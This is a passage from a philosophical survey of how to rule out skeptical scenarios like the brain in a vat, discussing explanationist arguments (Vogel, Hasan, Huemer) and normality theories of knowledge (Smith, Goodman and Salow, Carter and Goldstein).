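
Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, argues that skepticism about the external world is also self-undermining, though she uses no physics. Her skeptic claims that our experiences don't favor the ordinary hypothesis over the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, and that neither is more worthy of belief before we consider the evidence. Given closure, this implies that we aren't justified in most of our beliefs about the world.

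In probabilistic terms, the skeptic relies on White's result and on equal priors. Rinard responds to these indirectly, by arguing that the same reasoning leads to skepticism about the past. A brain in a vat could have existed for only one minute and have false memories of a whole life. Its memories would seem just like yours, so if you can't reject the hypothesis that you are an ordinary brain in a vat, you can't reject the hypothesis that you are this one either.

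Skepticism about the past extends to reasoning. Nobody can hold every step of a long argument in mind at once, so when you reach the conclusion, you rely on your memory of having gone through the earlier steps properly. If you aren't justified in believing anything about the past, you aren't justified in accepting the conclusion of any long argument. But the argument for this claim is itself long, so someone who accepts it holds a belief that she thinks it isn't rational for her to hold. Rinard compares her to an investor who is sure that his evidence doesn't support an 8% return from the stock market, but believes he will get one anyway and invests all his savings.

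Rinard concludes that it isn't rational to accept skepticism about the external world. She argues that suspending judgment about it isn't rational either, and that at least one option must be rationally permissible, so we should believe that skepticism is false.

One objection is that a person with a much better memory could hold the whole argument in mind at once. She could accept it without undermining herself, and it seems we should defer to someone who is like us but more capable. Rinard replies that we shouldn't always adopt the beliefs of such a person. We would need a long argument to work out what she would believe, so we would undermine ourselves if we became skeptics by deferring to her.

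Carroll and Rinard both reject a position because anyone who accepts it loses her reason for accepting it. Carroll rejects a theory about the universe, which could be true even if nobody could reasonably believe it, while Rinard rejects a claim about what we know and are justified in believing. Rinard does not say which of the skeptic's premises is false. But someone who accepts her conclusion, White's result and closure has a reason to reject the assumption of equal priors. That would be an indirect argument for giving the vat hypothesis a lower prior, and the agent could find it by reflection alone. Her twin in the vat could find it too, and it would lead the twin to a false belief about where she is.

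Rinard's argument doesn't establish how low the prior should be. Schwitzgebel's 1% skeptic can accept it, because she already gives the ordinary hypothesis a far higher probability than the vat hypothesis. The argument also doesn't help with local scenarios. Someone who suspects only that a red lamp is shining on her cup can doubt the cup's color while still trusting her memory and reasoning, so her doubt doesn't undermine itself.

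## Remoteness as poor explanation

If the vat scenario has a low prior probability, one possible reason is that it would explain the agent's experience badly. People often decide what to believe by comparing explanations. An agent who finds water under the kitchen sink believes that a pipe is leaking, because a leak explains the water better than a burglar who came in to pour it there. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Bertrand Russell used it against skepticism in 1912 (Beebe 2017, *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*). He granted that the whole of life could be a dream, but thought it simpler to suppose that objects independent of us cause our sensations.

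On this proposal, a scenario is remote if it explains the agent's experience much worse than an ordinary world would. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, argues that we need a general ground of this kind for rejecting skeptical hypotheses, and may not reject them just because they are skeptical. In one of his cases, Duke has taken a pill from one of two bottles and can't recall whether it was aspirin or LSD, which would make him hallucinate. He now seems to see a rabbit. If he followed a rule of trusting his eyes, he could conclude that he took the aspirin, although his evidence doesn't favor either bottle. We could limit the rule to global scenarios, but Vogel objects that we would still only be asserting that we may reject them, without explaining what is wrong with them. If they are poor explanations, we reject them for the same reason that we reject the burglar hypothesis.

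### What a simulation has to imitate

Vogel first made his case for the ordinary world in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) sets out that case and tries to improve on it. The skeptic in this debate copies the structure of the ordinary explanation. Suppose the agent feels a breeze from the window and sees a sheet of paper move on the desk. In the simulated version, a wind file in a computer causes the feeling of a breeze and activates a paper file, which causes the sight of the paper moving. Every object and causal connection has a counterpart, so the two explanations look equally good.

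Vogel replies that the simulation needs extra rules. Two cups can't be in the same place at the same time, and in the ordinary world this seems to follow from their being objects in space. In the computer, the counterpart of a place is some other property, such as a magnetic state on a disk, and two files can share such a property unless a further rule prevents it. With that rule, the agent has the same experiences as in the ordinary world, but the explanation of them includes a regularity that the ordinary explanation doesn't need. Other things being equal, Vogel prefers the explanation with fewer such regularities.

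As Hasan notes, forces between particles may be what actually keeps the cups apart, in which case the ordinary world needs an extra regularity too. Vogel has a safer example from geometry. Going from the door to the window by way of the table can't be shorter than going straight there. This is true of distances by their nature, but it is true of numbers in a computer's memory only if something makes it so.

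Hasan adds an argument from perspective. As the agent leans over her cup, the rim looks like a narrow ellipse, then a wider one, and finally a circle. One round shape and the geometry of projection explain the whole series. The same geometry explains why, from a train, the bushes by the track rush past while a distant barn hardly moves. Hasan thinks that a computer whose files have no shapes would need a separate regularity for each appearance. That seems hasty, because a video game generates many views of a scene from a few formulas. But a skeptic who appeals to such a program has to suppose both that it represents a three-dimensional world and that a machine runs it.

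A skeptical hypothesis can replace the machine with a demon who imagines the ordinary world and whose ideas cause the agent's experiences. This hypothesis takes only one sentence to state. It also needs no extra assumptions to explain geometry, since even a demon can't imagine a triangle with one side longer than the other two together. Hasan thinks this defeats Vogel's argument as it stands. Kevin McCain replied on Vogel's behalf that the hypothesis must also assume that the demon chooses to imagine such a world and sticks to his choice. Hasan answers that the ordinary hypothesis makes matching assumptions, that the world has a certain spatial arrangement and keeps it.

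Hasan himself replies that something complicated can have a short description. The demon needs an idea for every object, part and process that has an explanatory role in the ordinary world, so his mind is at least as complex as that world. He also needs a lasting intention to deceive, which has no counterpart in that world. If the skeptic drops the intention and says that the ideas simply cause experiences, the skeptic must explain why the agent experiences only her own surroundings, since the demon also has ideas of the atoms in the cup and of places far away. In the ordinary world, the explanation is that only some things affect her eyes.

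The skeptic could say that the demon also imagines the agent's eyes and brain, and that the imagined brain gives rise to her experiences as a real one would. The ordinary explanation needs some link between brains and experiences too, so this link may not be an extra assumption. The demon is still an extra assumption, so the ordinary explanation is still better, but by much less than Vogel or Hasan would like.

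(Someone might also deny that simulated space is an imitation. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers holds that spatial properties are whatever plays a certain role in motion, interaction and observation. If he is right, the simulated cup really has a shape, but then the agent isn't wrong about its shape either.)

### A hypothesis that fits any experience

Another problem with the vat hypothesis, Huemer (2016) argues in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, is that it would fit almost any experience. He starts with the general hypothesis that the agent is a brain in a vat and that scientists are giving her some experiences or other. To illustrate how little this predicts, he had a computer make 200 pictures by giving each point in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid a random color. Every picture looked like static. Most possible sequences of experience would be just as meaningless,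 so if all sequences were equally likely, a brain in a vat would almost certainly never seem to see a kitchen.

The scientists presumably wouldn't choose the brain's experiences at random, but they might want to give it pleasure, make it laugh, or produce the sensation of purple. Huemer thinks most such aims make more sense than simulating a dull, ordinary life. To do that, they would also need equipment that never causes a noticeable delay and an enormous program with no visible bugs. Only a few of the possible scientists and machines would produce experiences like ours.

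Suppose, using invented numbers, that the general vat hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.001 and gives the agent's experience a probability of 0.000001. The ordinary world hypothesis has a prior of 0.999 and gives her experience a probability of 0.01. By Bayes's theorem, we can compare the hypotheses after the experience by multiplying each one's prior by the probability it gives the experience.

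| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 |
| General vat | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Vat tailored to this experience | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.000000001 |

Dividing the second product by the first gives odds on the vat of about one in ten million.

The skeptic may object that the vat hypothesis was supposed to predict exactly this experience. The last row shows this tailored hypothesis, on which the agent is a brain in a vat *and* has this experience. Its prior is the prior of the general hypothesis, 0.001, multiplied by the probability that a vat would produce the experience, 0.000001. The experience is certain if the tailored hypothesis is true, but the lower prior exactly offsets this, so the odds are unchanged.

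Adding a story about the scientists' aims instead doesn't help. According to a discussion on Econlib, an added assumption that guarantees the evidence reduces the prior "by the same ratio (or more)" as it raises the likelihood. Any details in the story that the experience doesn't require make it less probable still.

The calculation is consistent with White's result that an experience can't count against a hypothesis that entails it. The experience raises the probability of the tailored hypothesis about a hundredfold, but only from one in a billion to one in ten million. After White's argument, the agent still needs an independent reason to give such a hypothesis a low prior. Huemer's reason is that the hypothesis picks out only one of the great many things a vat could do.

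The argument doesn't depend on the prior of 0.001 for the general hypothesis either. Even with equal priors for the vat and the ordinary world, the odds on the vat would be only one in ten thousand. So the skeptic has to challenge the claim that the ordinary world predicts our experience much better than a vat does.

One challenge is that the ordinary hypothesis, on which our senses are reliable, doesn't predict much either. A creature with reliable senses could be an octopus or live on Mars, and in a chaotic world even accurate perception would look like static. Huemer replies that the details of our experience are improbable on both the ordinary hypothesis and the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, and that he relies only on broad features, such as our seeming to perceive lasting objects. To predict these features, he has to add the assumption that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws.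 But the vat hypothesis needs the same assumption, since it includes a brain and a computer, and even then it doesn't lead us to expect coherent experiences.

A more serious challenge concerns how Huemer assigns probabilities. He relies on the Principle of Indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. But the results can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose all we know about a 100-mile journey is that it took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, it is 2/3. Huemer prefers the second answer because the speed explains the duration, not the other way around. For the same reason, he prefers to apply the principle to the possible scientists rather than the possible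 sequences of experience, but he doesn't try to estimate a number for them.

That number matters a great deal. Suppose most of those who could build a convincing simulation would want to re-create the lives of their ancestors. Our experience might then be about as likely in a simulation as in the ordinary world, and the odds would return to about one in a thousand. Huemer says the skeptic must find a natural way of dividing the possibilities that has this result. This seems fair when the deceiver is a demon whose aims we know nothing about. It is less convincing for simulations, because people who take them seriously can say why someone would build one.

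### Whether simpler explanations are likelier to be true

Beebe quotes a well-known objection to the whole approach from Bas van Fraassen, who thinks that we value simplicity and explanatory power because of our own interests, and that this gives us no reason to think theories with these virtues are true. Huemer's argument is less vulnerable to this objection than Vogel's, because how well a hypothesis predicts an experience affects its probability whether or not anyone finds the hypothesis appealing. Vogel has to assume that having fewer regularities makes an explanation more probable.

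Beebe responds that skeptics depend on explanation too. Like Cross, he thinks a conflicting hypothesis troubles us only if it explains something, as the disguised mule explains the stripes. Beebe argues that if a skeptical hypothesis must compete with the ordinary one as an explanation, explanatory merit can't be just a matter of taste, so a skeptic can't easily borrow van Fraassen's objection. But van Fraassen himself could reply that good stories trouble us for the same human reasons that we admire them.

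Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, grants that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors and asks how much this helps. The first of two arguments he considers is that there is a simplest theory but no most complicated one. Some worlds contain no simulations, some contain one, some contain a simulation within a simulation, and so on without end. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they have to shrink as the layers increase, and the only way to avoid an arbitrary peak is to make the simplest world the most probable.

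However, the simplest world may be only slightly more probable than the next simplest. Suppose that the world without simulations has a probability of 1%, and that each further layer of simulation gives a world 99% as probable as the one before. The simplest world is then the most probable single world, but the worlds with simulations have a combined probability of 99%.

Bradley's other argument starts by giving simple and complicated theories equal shares of the probability. If there is only one universe, either Newton's laws hold in it or they don't, and each possibility gets 1/4. If there is a second universe inside the first, the laws may hold in both, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each of these four possibilities gets 1/8. So every *detailed* skeptical hypothesis is less probable than a detailed ordinary one, but the argument doesn't lower the total probability of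 the skeptical hypotheses, which is what the agent needs to be low.

Bradley concludes that simplicity favors the ordinary world only slightly, and that skepticism remains a serious alternative. He sets aside Huemer's argument from prediction because the skeptic has designed the hypothesis to entail the evidence. But the tailoring calculation shows that designing the hypothesis this way lowers its prior probability. If the general vat hypothesis predicts our experience as badly as Huemer thinks, the ordinary world has a much larger advantage than simplicity alone can give it.

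### A brain that has only just entered the vat

Some philosophers argue that a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think about cups or brains, because it would never have had any contact with them. In *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2008), Briesen assumes this and considers how a skeptic could respond. The skeptic can suppose that the agent lived normally until five minutes ago, when someone put her brain in a vat and destroyed the earth. She learned what cups are from real cups, so she can now be wrong about whether there is one in front of her. She may remember experts telling her yesterday that such vats were more than fifty years away, but a machine that can simulate her experiences could probably replace her memories too.

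Briesen argues that this hypothesis is worse than the ordinary one. Let A be what explains normal perception and B what explains hallucinations. The ordinary explanation of her experiences consists of A and B. The skeptic needs both for the years before the vat, and also C, the computer, for the last five minutes. If the three are independent, then P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is less than P(A) × P(B) as long as C isn't certain. This argument doesn't assume that simpler theories are generally more likely to be true.

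A and B could both be true in a world with the computer, so the two explanations don't yet conflict. Briesen therefore adds to each the claim that nothing more is needed to explain the agent's experiences, and assumes that this claim is no more probable in the skeptic's explanation than in the ordinary one. This is a large assumption, because it comes close to assuming that C is probably false. In Schwarz's coin example, the explanation that includes the vat has the extra part, but the two explanations are equally probable.

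Without evidence like the coin, Briesen's assumption is reasonable. But his argument shows only that recent envatment is less probable than an ordinary life, and the difference could be tiny. He thinks this is enough for the agent to know that it hasn't happened, since a person can know something on evidence that merely makes it probable. The lottery suggests that such evidence isn't enough for knowledge.

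### From a better explanation to knowledge

Huemer answers the lottery case, though he is defending justified belief and sets aside questions about knowledge. He suggests that the ticket holder can't justifiably believe that her ticket lost because she knows that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about some other ticket. We have no such reason to distrust our grounds for rejecting the vat hypothesis. We would have one if, for instance, we knew that we were in some skeptical scenario and rejected the vat hypothesis only because it was one of many.

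If this is right, the agent is better placed to rule out being a brain in a vat than to rule out a single misleading experience. She knows that people's eyes occasionally fool them, and that each of those people could have reasoned just as she does. Huemer also wants to say that he is justified in believing that his car is where he parked it. But some people who remember parking just as clearly are wrong because a thief has taken their car, so his account seems to count against this belief too. He might reply that his memory is not closely parallel to theirs, but he would have to say what the difference is.

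Explanation may do better here than Huemer's account of the lottery. The agent's experience, like the reading on Dogramaci's fuel gauge, has a best explanation, which is that the cup is red, whereas the ticket holder isn't explaining anything when she infers from the odds that her ticket lost. But the red lamp would also explain the agent's experience, and may explain it just as well if her housemate often leaves one on. The proposal then gives the agent no ground for discounting the lamp, which is a merit.

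Most people who look at a cup don't seem to be explaining anything. In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds argues that skeptics mislead us into treating perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation, when their justification is of a different, perceptual kind. This is plausible for the belief that the cup is red, but less so for the belief that the experience is veridical, because an agent who is already thinking about how her experience relates to the cup would naturally explain the experience by the cup's presence.

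She doesn't need to know any geometry to think this. She expects the rim to look rounder as she leans over the cup, and would be astonished if it didn't. Hasan finds it plausible that ordinary people have something close to the justification he describes, though he doesn't argue for it. Such expectations suggest that she has some grasp of how well a solid, round cup explains what she sees. But on this proposal, the vat hypothesis counts as remote because it explains her experience worse than the cup does, and few people have compared the two explanations. She doesn't need to have compared them if the grounds for the ranking can be facts, but if the grounds must be reasons of her own, most people lack them until they have thought about skepticism.

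## Remoteness as abnormality

Few people have compared the vat hypothesis with the ordinary explanation of what they see, but nearly everyone assumes that if their eyes mislead them, there must be a reason. An agent who learned that her red-looking cup was white would look for a strange lamp or worry about her eyesight rather than accept that the cup had looked red for no reason. Normality theories build on the idea that being wrong needs an explanation in a way that being right does not. They rank scenarios by how normal they are, and hold that the agent knows whatever is true in all the sufficiently normal scenarios compatible with her evidence.

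### Errors that call for an explanation

In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith (2010) imagines a computer that sets its background color by picking a random value whenever its owner turns it on. One value in a million makes the screen red, and the rest make it blue. The owner turns it on and goes into the next room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the setup, walks in and sees a blue screen. Both men believe that the screen is blue.

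The owner's belief is more probable than Bruce's. Bruce could be hallucinating, or colored light could be falling on the screen, and these things are presumably more likely than one in a million. Yet Bruce seems to know that the screen is blue, while the owner ought to go and look. According to Smith, the difference is that an error by Bruce would need an explanation, whereas an error by the owner would not, because the number for red was as likely to come up as any other.

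Smith calls the relation between Bruce's evidence and his belief *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if some world that fits the evidence and in which the claim is true is more normal than every world that fits the evidence and in which the claim is false. A world is less normal the more explanation it requires. Smith argues that a belief is justified only if the evidence normically supports it, and he regards a justified belief as one that will be knowledge if circumstances are favorable.

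The agent's experience normally supports the claim that the cup is red, but a lottery ticket holder's evidence does not normally support her belief that she lost. Some ticket had to win, and her winning would need no more explanation than any other ticket's winning. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, credit normality theories with separating lottery beliefs from beliefs based on everyday perception and testimony.

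John Hawthorne worried that this distinction would not hold. If statistics can't justify the belief that a ticket lost, perhaps they can't justify the belief that a healthy friend won't die of a heart attack this week. Smith replies that we would want an explanation if a healthy friend suddenly died, but not if someone won a lottery.

Something can be normal in this sense without being frequent. If roadworks delay Tim every day, Smith thinks we can still say that he would normally be home by six, because we can always cite something that held him up.

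### A thermometer that reads 20

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, turn an ordering of this kind into a theory of knowledge. They use two relations. One situation can be *at least as normal* as another, and it can be *sufficiently more normal*. Their framework consists of five principles:

1. Whatever the agent knows is true.
2. She knows whatever her evidence entails.
3. She knows that she is not in any situation that is sufficiently less normal than her actual one.
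4. She can exclude a situation that fits her evidence only if some other situation that fits it is sufficiently more normal.
5. If she can't exclude a situation, then she can't exclude any situation that fits her evidence and is at least as normal.

Their own example is a man called Bjorn who steps on a cheap scale, but a thermometer works the same way. Suppose that it reads 20 degrees, that smaller errors are more normal than larger ones, and that errors of up to 2 degrees fall within the normal band. On one of the rules Goodman and Salow consider, a scenario counts if it shares the reading and is *either* within the normal band *or* at least as normal as the actual scenario. If the true temperature is T, the agent can exclude another temperature T′ only when:

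> |T′ − 20| > max(2, |T − 20|)

If the temperature is 20, the right-hand side is 2, and the agent knows that the temperature lies between 18 and 22. If the temperature is 25, the right-hand side is 5, and she knows only that the temperature lies between 15 and 25.

She has the same evidence whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 25, and in both cases she believes that it is between 18 and 22. When it is 20, she knows that it isn't 25, but when it is 25, it could be 20 for all she knows. If we count her state as veridical when the temperature is within 2 degrees of the reading, then she knows that her state is veridical in the first case, and in the second it isn't veridical.

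In terms of the general schema, the ranking *r* is the size of the error, whatever situation the agent is in. The threshold *t* is at least 2 and rises when her actual situation is less normal than that, so her actual situation always falls within it. Truth therefore doesn't have to be a separate requirement.

The rule has the odd result that if the temperature is exactly 22, the agent knows that it is no higher than 22, even though she would have been wrong if it were slightly higher. Timothy Williamson and others deny that anyone can have such "cliff-edge" knowledge. Another rule avoids this result by adding a margin, so that the agent can exclude only errors that exceed the actual error by more than 2 degrees.

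| True temperature | Range she knows, first rule | Range she knows, with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| 21 | 18 to 22 | 17 to 23 |
| 22 | 18 to 22 | 16 to 24 |
| 25 | 15 to 25 | 13 to 27 |

With the margin, an agent in a 21-degree room has a justified true belief that the temperature is between 18 and 22, but doesn't know it. An agent in a 20-degree room knows it but doesn't know that she knows it, because for all she knows it is 22 degrees, in which case she would know only that the temperature is between 16 and 24. On the first rule, she does know that she knows. Goodman and Salow leave the choice between the rules open.

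### Luck, and the twin in the vat

The fifth principle explains why an experience that matches the world by luck does not give knowledge. It would be no less normal for the drugged agent to have the same hallucination if the table were bare, so she can't rule out that it is bare.

Other theories have more trouble with Pritchard's example of Temp. Temp relies on a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate randomly, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating so that the room matches them. Temp could not easily be wrong, so his belief is safe, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Goodman and Salow point out that a broken thermometer with no helper is at least as normal as one with a helper, so Temp can't rule out that his reading is false.

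Beddor and Pavese, in *Modal Virtue Epistemology*, agree about Temp. On their theory, someone knows something if her belief is true in every world where conditions are at least as normal for the task as they actually are. They also use this theory to explain how someone can know something she could easily have been wrong about. In a case from Christoph Kelp, Russell reads the time from a working clock at 3:00. A demon wants him to believe that it is 3:00, and would have moved the hands if Russell had looked a minute earlier or later. Russell seems to know the time. Beddor and Pavese can agree, because a world where the demon interferes is less normal than one where it only waits.

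The agent whose housemate often leaves a red lamp on should not count as knowing the cup's color, even on a morning when the lamp is off. Beddor and Pavese discuss a similar case, in which Henry drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. Conditions there are abnormal for recognizing barns, and arguably they would have been no more abnormal if he had looked at a fake. Similarly, a morning with the lamp on is hardly less normal in that kitchen than a morning with it off.

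For the twin who has always been in a vat, a normality theory gives a better verdict than a theory based on distance. If she came to believe that she was in a vat, her belief would be true in all the worlds close to her own. Goodman and Salow mention an argument by Ofra Magidor that, if knowledge is safe belief, brains that are securely in vats can know that they are. But being in a kitchen is consistent with all the twin's evidence and more normal than being in a vat, so on the normality framework she can't rule it out, and doesn't know that she is in a vat.

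Ranking every scenario on a single scale creates a problem. Suppose the agent is looking at a red cup in good light, but the kitchen clock has gone badly wrong. Her situation is already abnormal, so the threshold rises, perhaps far enough that she can no longer exclude the red lamp. But a broken clock shouldn't stop her from knowing the color of a cup. Goodman and Salow consider ordering situations along several dimensions, so that one situation is at least as normal as another only if it is at least as normal on *every* dimension. A kitchen with a bad clock and good light is then neither more nor less normal than one with a good clock and a red lamp, and the first rule lets her exclude the lamp.

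This is a problem when there are hundreds of dimensions. If nothing has gone badly wrong on any of them, the agent knows that nothing has, even if it was very probable that something would. The rule with the margin has a worse problem with this ordering, because a single small abnormality would destroy the agent's knowledge of everything unrelated to it.

### What makes accuracy normal

So far the ordering has put accurate scenarios first without explaining why. One explanation is statistical. In *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), Goodman and Salow define normality by probability given the agent's evidence. They compare the probabilities of answers to a question, such as "How warm is it?", rather than those of fully detailed situations. The relevant question depends on the conversation. One situation is at least as normal as another if its answer is at least as probable. The first is *sufficiently*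 more normal than the second if it is very probable, given that the actual situation is no more normal than the first, that the actual situation is more normal than the second.

This account guarantees that nobody knows anything improbable. If the question is "Which ticket won?", it also correctly implies that a ticket holder doesn't know she lost, because all the answers are equally probable and so equally normal. But if the question is "Did my ticket win?", there are only two answers, and "no" is almost certain, so the account implies that she does know she lost. "Is this experience veridical?" also has two answers. If the agent knows that her experience is veridical only because one answer is much more probable than the other, she is in no better position than the ticket holder. Goodman and Salow could say that people naturally consider the longer list of answers when they think about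 lotteries, but someone could equally ask the agent *which* of her many experiences are misleading.

Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), argues against the statistical account with a coin-flipping example. If someone flips 100 fair coins, the chance of getting between 42 and 58 heads is over 90%. If the threshold is 90% and the question is "How many heads?", then on Goodman and Salow's account you can justifiably believe that the number will be in that range. Now suppose that each possible sequence of heads and tails belongs to a lottery ticket. Your sequence has 59 heads and Bruce's has 58. You could then justifiably believe that your ticket will lose, but not that his will, so it would seem rational to offer him money to swap, even though every sequence is equally likely.

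Smith adds that someone could paint a yellow dot on one side of each coin, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails. It would then be just as natural to expect between 42 and 58 dots to face up. That expectation rules out different sequences, even though the paint doesn't affect how the coins land. Goodman and Salow can say that each belief is justified relative to its own question. But as Smith points out, it can't be rational to pay for Bruce's ticket relative to one question and irrational relative to another.

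Smith prefers to say that no sequence of heads and tails is less normal than any other, not even 100 heads in a row. But the errors of a measuring instrument can also come from many tiny random disturbances that add up, so if we can't exclude 100 heads, it is not obvious how we could exclude a large error in a thermometer. Smith replies that an instrument, unlike a set of coins, has a function. A large error means that something has interfered with the instrument's working, even if the interference was random, whereas nothing has gone wrong with coins that all land heads.

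So explanation must be supplemented by function, at least for instruments. The agent's eyes presumably have a function too, which biologists might be able to identify. But Ganson argues in *Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs* that normal functioning for a species can include inaccuracy, because sensory systems involve trade-offs. For example, an animal might do better with senses that often register a predator where there is none than with senses that occasionally miss one. If so, a false alarm is an error but not a malfunction, and biological function may make accuracy normal for only some kinds of experience.

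Beddor and Pavese propose that normal conditions for a task are those we would consider *fair* for performing and assessing it. They distinguish these from common conditions and from favorable ones. Marie is terrible at basketball, but a guardian angel guides every shot she takes into the basket. Her conditions are as favorable as they can be, but they don't make her skillful. She still wouldn't be skillful if such help were common because most players had angels. For looking at a cup, fair conditions would presumably include decent light and no drugs. Beddor and Pavese expect fairness to be hard to define without circularity, and rely on our intuitions about cases.

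### A creature that has always been wrong

The twin is a hard case for these accounts because she has spent her whole life in the vat, and none of her experiences of the world has ever been veridical. If accuracy had to be frequent to be normal, it would not be normal for her. Goodman and Salow's statistical account avoids this result because its probabilities depend on evidence, and the twin may share all the agent's evidence. But being in the vat is then abnormal only if it has a low prior probability, so the account depends on what justifies that prior.

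An appeal to function depends on the twin's history. On a common view, the function of an organ is what natural selection favored it for. If the twin's brain came from human parents, its visual system has the function of guiding a body around a real world, and her false experiences depart from that function. A Boltzmann brain has no ancestors, so on this view none of its parts has a function for its errors to depart from.

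Smith's account fits an agent whose brain was recently put in a vat better than one whose brain has always been in one. If someone put the agent's brain in a vat last night, the machine is interfering with her sight much as the roadworks interfere with Tim's journey. But the twin's machine doesn't interrupt anything, because without it she would have had no experiences at all. In her world, experience ordinarily comes from the machine, and an accurate experience would be surprising. Smith could reply that the whole arrangement, with a machine that produces a coherent but false life, takes more explaining than a kitchen does. That may be true, but the reply depends on comparing two large explanations, as Vogel and Huemer do, which goes well beyond the everyday thought that a mistake needs a reason.

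Goodman and Salow have a general reply to the worry that what is normal varies from world to world. They define a situation so that it includes the facts about what is typical in it. For example, a situation in which Anna typically goes to bed late and does so tonight is more normal than one in which she typically goes to bed late but goes early tonight, whichever situation is actual. In the same way, a kitchen can be more normal than a vat even for someone in a vat. This makes the ranking stable, but it doesn't explain why the kitchen comes first. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow mostly leave normality undefined and let its role in their theory of knowledge fix what it means. That is a reasonable way to study the structure of ordinary knowledge, but a skeptic who doubts that we have any has no reason to accept the ordering.

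On Beddor and Pavese's account, having no eyes is presumably an unfair condition for judging the color of a cup, no matter how many creatures have none. So accuracy is normal for the twin too. But the standard applied to her comes from people who take themselves to see cups.

### Flukes and normal mistakes

Dogramaci asked how a person could know that her present experience isn't a one-off error without reasoning like a lottery ticket holder. A normality theorist can answer that even one misleading experience would call for an explanation. If she is in fact seeing a red cup in good light, she can know that no such error is occurring, and her knowledge doesn't rest on such errors being rare.

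This answer doesn't cover flukes that would need no explanation. In another of Smith's cases, someone shuts a cat in a box and flips 100 coins. One particular sequence, with a chance of about one in 10³⁰, will release a lethal gas, and any other will free the cat. On Smith's view, once you learn of this arrangement, you can no longer justifiably believe that the cat is alive, only that it is overwhelmingly likely to be. Smith says that Goodman and Salow's account has the same result for many of the possible sequences.

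The same can happen with a measurement. According to Smith, you can know that random errors occur and still be justified in trusting a reading. But you may lose that justification if you know that a random process has taken place and that one of its outcomes would have badly distorted the reading, even if you don't know which one. The agent would be in this position if she learned that some random event in her retina would have made a white cup look red. She could then no longer know that her experience is veridical, however small the chance of that event. This is hard to believe, because if the chance were one in 10³⁰, she would have much more reason to worry about the lamp.

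Some mistakes are normal, as Carter and Goldstein (2021) illustrate in *The Normality of Error* with a weather station that has 100 instruments. It would be abnormal for any particular instrument to be wrong, but also abnormal for all 100 to be right. They conclude that no single ordering of worlds by normality is enough. On their view, a person knows something if every world in which it is false is significantly less normal than her own *on some ordering or other*.

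In one example, thermometers in two rooms both read 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and the normal total error for the pair is 10 degrees. Suppose both rooms are really at 70, so the total error is exactly normal. If the margin for the total is 7.5 degrees, the agent knows that the total error is between 2.5 and 17.5 degrees, and therefore that at least one thermometer is wrong. But she does not know of either one that it is wrong. If both had been exactly right, she could not have known that at least one was wrong, so a person does not always know the most when she is free from error.

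Carter and Goldstein count a belief as justified if the person can't rule out that it is knowledge. In the example, the agent is justified in believing of each room separately that its temperature is within 2.5 degrees of the reading, but not of both rooms together. The same goes for her experiences over a lifetime. It would be abnormal if none of them had ever misled her, and she may know that some did. She can still know that her present experience of the cup is veridical, as long as she doesn't conclude that all her experiences are.

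### Whether she needs reasons for the ordering

Goodman and Salow's five principles don't require the agent to have thought about what is normal, but Goodman and Salow don't hold that a reliable method is enough for knowledge. Suppose Bjorn has good reason to think that his scale is a cheap one, but it is really a laboratory instrument. Today its error is extreme for a laboratory scale, though it would be ordinary for a cheap one. Goodman and Salow argue that Bjorn knows less about his weight than he would if the scale really were cheap. A situation in which he has a cheap scale with an extreme error is at least as normal as his actual situation, so he can't rule it out. On their view, what a person knows depends partly on her evidence about her methods, so they can also deny that BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, who has no evidence of his power, knows where the President is.

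Bjorn can find out how good his scale is by putting known weights on it or asking someone who has. The agent can test her eyes in a similar way, but only by trusting her senses in general.

Her position is better than it was when remoteness meant distance, because a normality theory that ranks being in a kitchen as more normal than being in a vat gives her and her twin the same ranking. The only thing she can't establish by reflection is that her own situation is near the top of it. On the rule without a margin, if her situation is normal and she knows what her evidence is, she also knows that she knows. She then has a reply to Stroud, who complained that she could say only that she has knowledge if her belief meets the externalist's conditions. She can reply that she knows it does meet them. Her twin would say the same and be wrong, as the person in the 25-degree room would be if she said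 that she knew the temperature was between 18 and 22.

If an agent's grounds must be her own reasons, most people have some in the red lamp case. They have seen odd lighting before and found its cause, and a cup that changed color for no reason would puzzle them. More people have this kind of understanding than have compared the vat hypothesis with its rivals. But it comes from mistakes that people later discovered, and nobody has discovered that her whole life was a mistake of this kind.

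## Views that reject one of the premises

An agent who judges the vat scenario distant, improbable, poorly explained or abnormal accepts the three-premise argument and tries to supply the grounds it requires. Other philosophers think the argument requires too much or misdescribes her position. Some hold that she can trust her eyes without already having a case against error. Others hold that what she sees can rule out error, or that someone who had always been in a vat would not be mistaken about much.

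### Justification without a prior case

Pryor defends dogmatism, the view about justified belief that White's probability argument targets. On this view, the agent's experience as of a red cup gives her some justification for believing that the cup is red, and this justification does not depend on her having justification for believing anything else. She needs no evidence that her eyes are reliable, and she need not even notice that she is having an experience. If someone asks what justifies her belief, she will probably say that she can just see the cup, and Pryor thinks we should take this answer at face value until an objection forces us to give it up.

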